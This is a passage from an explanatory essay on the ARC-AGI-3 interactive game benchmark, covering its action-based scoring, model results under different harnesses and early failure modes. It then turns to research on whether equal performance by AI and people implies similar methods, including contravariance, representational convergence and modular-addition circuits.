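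The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nothing happens until they act, so fast reflexes are no advantage. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, while later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and any close resemblance to existing games. Models are told only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to submit an action.

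ARC Prize made 25 of the games public. It bases its official scores on 55 harder games that it keeps private, and uses another 55 for a yearly contest.

### Counting actions

Each key press or click counts as one action. Thinking does not count, however long it takes, and neither does running code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level a model completes:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the model took)²

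If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, trying everything until something works leads to a low score. A model that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a slightly wasteful level elsewhere, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

Later levels also count for more, in proportion to their number. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. A model completes the first level in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

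(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 1.69/21 = 8%

A model can therefore complete half the levels and still score 8%, so a low score does not mean that it understood nothing.

The human baseline comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play at a test centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for puzzle skill. About ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values when there are two. It therefore represents a typical successful player, and people who got stuck earlier don't affect it. Only two of 14 people completed the last level of the game bp35, so the baseline for that level should be the higher of their two action counts.

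ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100%, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person would. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. From the same records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on those games. An online critic, momom2, objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the measure guarantees high scores for people, penalizes anything less, and cannot show superhuman play.

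A score of 100% is therefore a stricter standard than matching the average tester, which seems to require only about 50%. The exact figure for the private games is unknown, but it is probably lower because those games are harder for people too.

### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Scores stayed under 2% until the summer, then rose rapidly. They also came to depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls its input, memory and allowed actions during the test.

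ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer offers to all customers. It preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
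|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the October and November models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's own list gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Fable 5.2's listed score of 97.7% must come from the adapter, because its standard-harness score is lower. Gemini 4 Carbon's listed 99.1% probably does too, since the list shows the adapter score for the other leading models.

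Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so the ranking depends on which one ARC Prize uses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

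With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to explore much more than people, even when the models succeeded.

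However, comparing the number of actions is somewhat unfair to people. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they finished and gave them 90 minutes for about nine games, so they had good reason to save time but little reason to save key presses. Pressing a key just to see what happened took a second, and they might have used fewer actions if each one had cost them money.

### What the early models got wrong

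In May, when the best models still scored below 1%, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts to find out why. Staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

The most frequent failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it could help solve the game. When Claude Opus 4.7 played cd82, it had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined these facts into the rule that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern, and it scored 0% on the game.

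The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, and then wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 misidentified ls20, which involves combinations of keys, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The model drew an analogy without abstracting, because it had not found a rule that held in the new game.

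A model could also complete a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 mistakenly treated clicking as a way to teleport its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, and the model won it in 37 actions. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the game, just as a right answer to a grid puzzle may come from an unintended rule.

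The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In ar25, where movements are mirrored, it mentioned the mirror effect and then returned to the possibility that the game was Tetris or the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because the official runs did not show its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to use a separate setup that prompted it to explain its reasoning.

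### Equations, notes and programs

Two months later, Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that it finished four of them at or above human level. The model translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

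An equation of this kind gives the position of a mirror image. If the mirror is at column 30 and a piece is at column 24, the piece's image is at 2 × 30 − 24 = 36. If the piece moves to column 26, the image moves to 34. A player who has the equation can work out where both will end up before pressing a key. Opus 4.7 had often failed to get from a local effect to a working model like this one.

GPT-6 Astra developed a private shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured parts of a mechanism, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and the 10 stand for colours, and the steps have to happen in that order. Other notes recorded where to click for each operation. In wa30, it kept track of the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were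 more precise and denser.

These notes describe future actions, so they are planning in the sense used here if they also influence what the model does. They probably do, because the standard harness carries them forward for later moves, but models do not always act on the reasoning they write. Researchers could test this by changing a step in the plan and checking whether the model's next moves change too, which would be much easier than changing activity inside a network. ARC Prize does not report such a test.

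ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness from an outside team that let it run code. Astra used this to build tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened on the screen. Its tools across the games included search algorithms, so at least part of its planning in this setup was conventional search.

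### What the harness contributes

OpenAI started the dispute over harnesses in July, when it argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was largely due to forgetting. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 past screens.

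When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, however, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score.

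ARC Prize originally worried about a different kind of harness, one that contains people's knowledge of the games. Its researchers showed that a harness replaying human moves gets 100% on the public set, a score that doesn't measure the model's ability. They also tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way.

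The Provider Adapter does not have this problem, because it contains no strategies for the games. It supplies memory, which people have without any harness. A person using the standard harness as a model does would forget their train of thought after every key press and have to rely on notes. The adapter is therefore arguably fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness tests how well a model chooses what to write down.

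GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder private games, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar settings, reached only 38.3% on the easier public ones. Memory alone does not explain the best scores, so the model itself must have become much better at working out the games.

It is less clear which part of the adapter matters most. The adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used about half as many tokens with the adapter and finished in less than a third of the time.

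More elaborate harnesses can make up for a weaker model. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The group Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's own contest, where entrants must publish their methods, with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize describes the group's leading entry at mid-year as a small language model that treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running Python code as it played. Such systems are designed for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of how a model would cope with a task that nobody had prepared it for.

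### Is this how people play?

Astra plays broadly as a person might, by trying the controls, forming a theory of the game, choosing a goal and planning towards it. But the designers built the games to require these steps, so almost any successful player would take them. Whether Astra's method is human depends on how it carries out each step, and the known details differ from how people do it.

People look at a picture and see objects, while the models in these tests receive each screen as text. This difference mattered a great deal in the grid puzzles. People in ARC Prize's tests also had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so they had to keep the rules and their plans in their heads, while Astra could write down exact coordinates and look them up later.

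The number of actions measures how much experience a player needed, but not how much thought. People typically spent seven or eight minutes on a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid each person about $13 per game attempted. These costs don't measure mental effort, but they suggest that Astra did a lot of computation for each action it saved.

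Astra may not need long deliberation before each move, though, because it still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This result is closer to intuitive play than its others but is not a clean test of intuition, because the model could still write notes in its replies and use them later.

It is also unclear whether the early models' mistakes set them apart from people. Someone who sees a paddle-like shape at the bottom of the screen might think of Breakout too. The May analysis covered only models, and the records of human play show which keys people pressed but not what they were thinking.

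Researchers could test weak equivalence with those records, 342 of which ARC Prize has published move by move. They could check whether a model tries the same things first as people do, gets stuck on the same levels and makes the same false starts. Astra is unlikely to match people closely, because it uses half as many actions as the typical person and so cannot be making the same moves.

### How far the skill extends

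Developers may have trained their models on similar games. The games that count towards official scores are private, but the format has been public since the preview in 2025, and anyone could generate many imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that training on such imitations could raise scores without improving a model at anything else. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format was known. Anthropic has not explained the model's improvement.

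The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning would expect these results from a model trained on games of the same type.

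Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that a single bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved on Witness in general, but by less. The two agree that some of the skill carries over to other games, but not on how much. These results are for Opus 5, not the models that have since scored close to 100%.

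The gap between static puzzles and games is another reason for caution. ARC Prize's list includes several models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but very badly here:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
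| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Inkling 2 Small may have been trained on enough ARC-like puzzles that its puzzle score overstates its general ability to find rules. It may also be able to find a rule from given examples but be unable to choose actions that would reveal one, or fail to retain what it has learned over hundreds of moves.

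Part of the gap could also come from the test. The squared score pushes partial success towards zero, and the list does not show whether these models had the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% here with the standard harness, and OpenAI's two memory settings alone nearly tripled its score on the public games. Running Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 with both harnesses, and recording levels completed as well as scores, would show how much of the 70 points comes from memory.

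## Whether equal performance shows a similar method

The best AI models now do at least as well as most people on grid puzzles and unfamiliar games. Their scores don't measure how they do it, but some researchers argue that any two systems that succeed at a hard enough task probably work in similar ways. If so, equal performance would be evidence that the models use methods similar to people's, and harder tasks would provide stronger evidence.

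### Why hard tasks might force similar solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, count one task as harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. The harder task therefore cannot have more solutions, and it usually has fewer. They call this the contravariance principle. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, whatever the angle or light.

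Their argument has four steps:

1. A hard task rules out most of the ways a system could work.
2. If few ways remain, systems that succeed will probably share the features that the task requires.
3. Recognising objects in photographs is hard, and both people and some artificial networks can do it.
4. People and those networks therefore probably share important features.

The main evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained networks to label photographs, without any data from brains, and found that the networks' internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual areas. Untrained networks and layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area predicted it less well. Cao and Yamins compare this to evolution, which produced fins in several separate lineages.

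The second step is the weakest, because even if a problem has few solutions, they may not be similar. For example, a maze may have only two exits, on opposite sides. Cao and Yamins treat the principle as a rule of thumb. They accept that brains and machines face different limits on energy, speed and materials, which may lead them to different solutions.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for artificial networks. Take two networks that do the same task, and suppose that in two consecutive layers a linear formula converts the activity of one network into that of the other. The formula could mix the units, so that one unit in the first network corresponds to a blend of several in the second. The theorem shows that units that matter for the task cannot be mixed in this way. Each must match a single unit in the other network, apart from a change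 of scale. The reason is that a typical unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, which puts a kink in its response, and blending units would put the kinks in the wrong places. The share of a layer's units that match is at least

*m* / *d*

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number that any network of the same design would need there to do the task. If the task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% must match. If it needs only 5, the theorem guarantees only 5%. A second theorem extends the match backwards from the last layer to earlier ones, provided that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that they contain no redundant units.

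Language models are unlikely to be minimal. A hand-built network can add ten-digit numbers with 95 parameters, so a model with billions could use many other methods. Yamins and Nayebi say researchers still need to test whether brains are minimal enough for the result to apply.

### Do models come to represent the world alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader kind of convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learned from text and another from pictures, because both reflect the same world. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together, such as whether two models both represent cats as more similar to dogs than to lorries. They found that the representations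 of more capable models were more alike.

Part of this trend may come from how researchers measured it. Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, and so can comparisons that try many pairs of layers and keep the best match. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend largely disappeared after this correction for measures of the overall arrangement of items, but remained for measures of which items are nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend in the overall arrangement, so they consider that question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence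 for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

Even complete agreement between two models would not show that they use the same method, just as two drivers with identical maps can choose their routes differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related argument that representations may be similar by coincidence, so one also has to examine what the system does with them.

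### A shared result does not prove a shared cause

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to how researchers draw conclusions about minds and brains from the performance of models. Researchers often reason that if a model works like the mind, it will perform as people do; this model performs as people do; so it works like the mind. According to a University of Basel talk announcement (2021) based on their work, this looks like a valid deduction but commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, a program that adds by carrying will answer 95 to 36 + 59, but so could a program that uses another method. Block's table machine also relies on the fact that different methods can produce the same performance.

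Multiple realizability is the related philosophical idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state or perform the same function. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that a human and an octopus could both be in pain even though their brains differ greatly. Different hardware alone does not rule out strong equivalence, but two systems can also perform the same function with different algorithms, just as people add 36 and 59 in different ways.

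These objections defeat the claim that equal performance proves a similar method. Cao and Yamins make the weaker claim that a similar method is sometimes the most probable explanation. Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence:

odds of a similar method after the result = odds before × P(result if the methods are similar) / P(result if they differ)

For the answer 95, both probabilities are close to 1 if every method under consideration is sound, so the answer hardly changes the odds. A network's success at predicting the activity of neurons it was never trained on changes the odds more, because most networks would fail. Cao and Yamins compare this to the X-ray photographs that supported Watson and Crick's model of DNA, since a very different molecule would probably have produced a different pattern of spots.

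Howson points out that an AI's success is evidence of a humanlike method only if the AI would be unlikely to succeed without one. The dispute therefore depends on how many different methods could produce the same result. For small tasks, researchers can investigate this by training several networks on the same task and examining how each one does it.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The task used 59 numbers instead of 12.

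Some networks seemed to add angles, as in the Clock account of GPT-J. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1.

Others seemed to use a method the researchers called Pizza. It finds the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3, which lies inside the dial at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The midpoint of 4 and 9, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees, and doubling that gives 390 degrees, the same position as 30. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for other answers divide the dial like cuts in a pizza.

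Taking an average is easier for these networks than the multiplication that the Clock requires, but Pizza has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. A network can get around this by using several dials with the numbers in different orders. The two methods give each possible answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

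Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle one unit takes up on the dial. The extra factor in Pizza's score shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the dial, and is zero when they are opposite each other.

Zhong and colleagues told the Clock and Pizza methods apart by testing whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. It did in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, but did not clearly do so in the standard version. When the researchers restricted the fixed-attention network to a single dial, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. That network got 32.8% of answers right with one dial and 91.4% with three, while the standard network got all of them right with three.

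The networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as the researchers moved from fixed to learned attention. Among the one-layer networks that answered every test question correctly, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles. These networks were weakly equivalent on the test questions but appeared to use at least three kinds of method.

Two later studies found that the methods have more in common. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe Clock and Pizza as versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how several remainders can identify a number. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so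 on. The number must be 10, because no other number in the range is on both lists.

The networks seem to do this approximately. Each neuron responds to a group of nearby answers on one dial, and the groups from several dials overlap most at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The number of dials grew only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, as their theory predicted. But they describe the algorithm as a template that leaves the details open, just as two programs can use the same search procedure but store their data differently. On this account, whether Clock and Pizza are the same method depends on how much detail the description includes.

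In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network do not differ, even in the details. They examined the input to the neurons after the attention layer in two of the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind. If the standard network were adding angles, this input should form the rim of a circle. In both networks it formed a filled disc, as Pizza predicts, and the disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers argue that networks could use the Clock in theory but do not learn it in practice. A network that kept the two numbers separate instead of adding their codes did produce a different shape, a torus.

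Zhong and colleagues had inferred the algorithms mainly from the networks' outputs and how these responded to changes in the input. Their case shows that such evidence can suggest two different algorithms even when the networks' activity between input and output looks the same. This is also a reason to re-examine the Clock account of GPT-J, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles.

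Neither the differences nor the similarities between the networks' methods settle the argument about hard tasks. Cao and Yamins expect simple tasks to have many solutions, so they advise against studying simplified versions. Networks of several designs converged on using waves, but people do not seem to use them for this task. Asked to add 40 and 30 on a clock with 59 numbers, a person would probably work out 70 and subtract 59 to get 11.

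### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network receives a point's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they found interesting. The researchers rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that computed the same thing. They then trained another network to reproduce the same picture using stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of making many small adjustments to reduce error. The picture shows a network's output for every input, so comparing outputs could not distinguish the two networks.

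The researchers also drew each neuron's activity as a picture. The evolved network built the skull from orderly parts, while the trained one was a disorganised patchwork, which Kumar and colleagues call fractured and entangled. A network is fractured if it represents one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In an entangled image generator, for example, changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves behind them.

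The difference shows when a network is adjusted or learns something new. A neuron that responds equally to the left and right sides of the picture can supply both halves of a face, so one adjustment changes both eyes. A network that learned each half separately would need two. In the trained networks, changing a connection tended to distort the picture incoherently. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), links orderly networks to forgetting less when they learn something new.

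Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, and that this limits how well they generalise, create and learn. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each learn one picture, and they say they do not consider Picbreeder a better training method in general. The comparison also changes two things at once, because Picbreeder had no target picture and favoured networks whose variants people liked. At least some of what Claude 3.5 Haiku learned about addition is not fractured, because the model uses the same unit for 6 + 9 in very different texts.

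### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts the paths of planets has learned the law behind them. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits in the early 1600s. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The force depends on the two masses and the distance *r* between them, and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

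The researchers trained a transformer on planetary paths, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then used an "inductive bias probe". An inductive bias is a tendency to extend limited data in one way instead of another. After 2, 4, 8, one person may expect 16 because the numbers double, and another may expect 14 because the gaps grow by two. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one tests how the model extends a small amount of new data to other cases.

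The new task was to predict the force on a planet. Given a few examples, a model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should make predictions consistent with that law. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, but the one they found made no physical sense.

A model can predict a planet's orbit around a single star without using forces, because the planet follows nearly the same ellipse each time. The model could continue the ellipse from earlier positions, much as Kepler could have done. If a third body passed close by, the planet would leave that ellipse, and the model's predictions would differ from those calculated with Newton's law, which would still apply.

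The experiment shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee knowledge of the underlying law, but it does not show that the model's method is unlike a human one. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions long before Newton, and people can catch a ball without knowing any equation for its path. The probe tests what the model learns easily from new data, which may differ from what it uses to predict orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that a model about the size of GPT-2 still failed with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the original experiment left the cause unclear. A larger or differently designed model might do better.

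### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Matched performance | Which of the methods that could earn the score produced it |
| Error patterns | Whether two systems are weakly equivalent on the questions tested | Whether two methods merely share a weakness |
| Timing | How the amount of work grows with the problem | Which steps take up the time |
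| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether the method works beyond familiar cases | Whether a failure comes from a wrong rule or from carrying out the right one imprecisely |
| Probes | That a network's activity carries some information | Whether the network uses it |
| Interventions | That a particular piece of activity affects behaviour | What the rest of the procedure is |
| Learning cost | How readily a system picks up a rule | How much its earlier experience helped |

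Error patterns are informative only after a correction for chance. Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A common measure removes this chance agreement:

agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If an AI and a person are both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A result of 1 would show only that they miss the same questions. To establish weak equivalence, researchers also have to check that the AI's wrong answers match the person's.

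Timing can rule out some methods, but it rarely leaves only one. Sternberg's straight line could also come from a process that checked all the letters at once but slowed down as their number grew.

A failure on unfamiliar inputs can be just as ambiguous. The Sokoban network failed on long corridors, but after researchers strengthened its kernels, it could solve longer corridors than before. Without that result, the failure might have suggested that the network had memorised small boards.

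It is hard to compare how much experience people and models need to learn a task, because both always bring earlier learning to it. Someone who solves a grid puzzle from three examples has years of experience with objects, and a language model has trained on trillions of tokens.

Intervening on a system's internal workings gives the best evidence about the procedure it uses, but researchers can do this mostly with machines. In people, they rely on cruder methods, such as brain stimulation or studying the effects of injuries. A claim of strong equivalence, that the machine and the person use the same procedure, therefore usually rests on direct evidence about the machine and indirect evidence about the person.

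### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Two systems can get the same score using different methods, or different scores despite having similar abilities. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it actually does on a given occasion. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines as they do to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

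Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, each with an example from vision:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes they found made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
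- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot call it a meaningless pattern. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

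*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. Scores can mislead in both directions. On grid puzzles, o3's scores understated its grasp of the rules when the puzzles were given as pictures and overstated it when they were given as digits.

The distinction could also be used to excuse any failure by blaming the test. Firestone suggests removing the likely obstacles and testing again. Chimpanzees cannot produce human speech sounds, so researchers studying whether a chimpanzee could learn language taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really differ in their ability to learn language.

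Firestone's example of a real difference between people and machines is a 2018 study in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. None did much better than chance, although they could tell whether shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The task was simple and gave people and networks the same two possible answers, so the test's design is unlikely to explain the difference. But not every kind of network fails at such comparisons, since the attention heads in Llama 3 70B can tell whether two words match.

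## The forecast that AI without human methods would fall short

People who doubt that AI will reach human level often point to something that people do and machines apparently don't, such as forming a concept from a few examples. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's ability at a task depends on a certain method.
2. The AI system lacks that method.
3. Nothing else the system can learn does the same job at a bearable cost.
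4. Therefore the system will stay below human level at the task.

The argument fails without premise 3, which often goes unstated. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't use the school method of addition, but it adds better than any pupil.

Premise 1 is hard to establish because researchers often do not know which method people use. Studdiford and Lupyan's results, for example, cast doubt on the common view that quick everyday judgements depend on abstract world models. When people have several methods for a task, as they do for adding 36 and 59, their ability does not depend on any single one.

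Researchers have to look inside the system to test premise 2, because the system's design does not reveal everything it has learned. Nobody built symbols into Llama 3 70B, but it developed something close to them. The premise is true in other cases. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying.

The argument therefore usually depends on whether another method would work and how much it would cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to measure that cost by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which costs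 roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, increased speed by about 1% and 1.5%. On this task, premise 3 held for those models once the budget was large enough, though newer models may do better.

### Byrnes's doubts about transformers

Steven Byrnes (2020) states the forecast most clearly, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, was writing about GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and its possible successors. He had "very low confidence" in the essay and almost deleted it. In 2023 he added a warning not to assume he still agreed with it.

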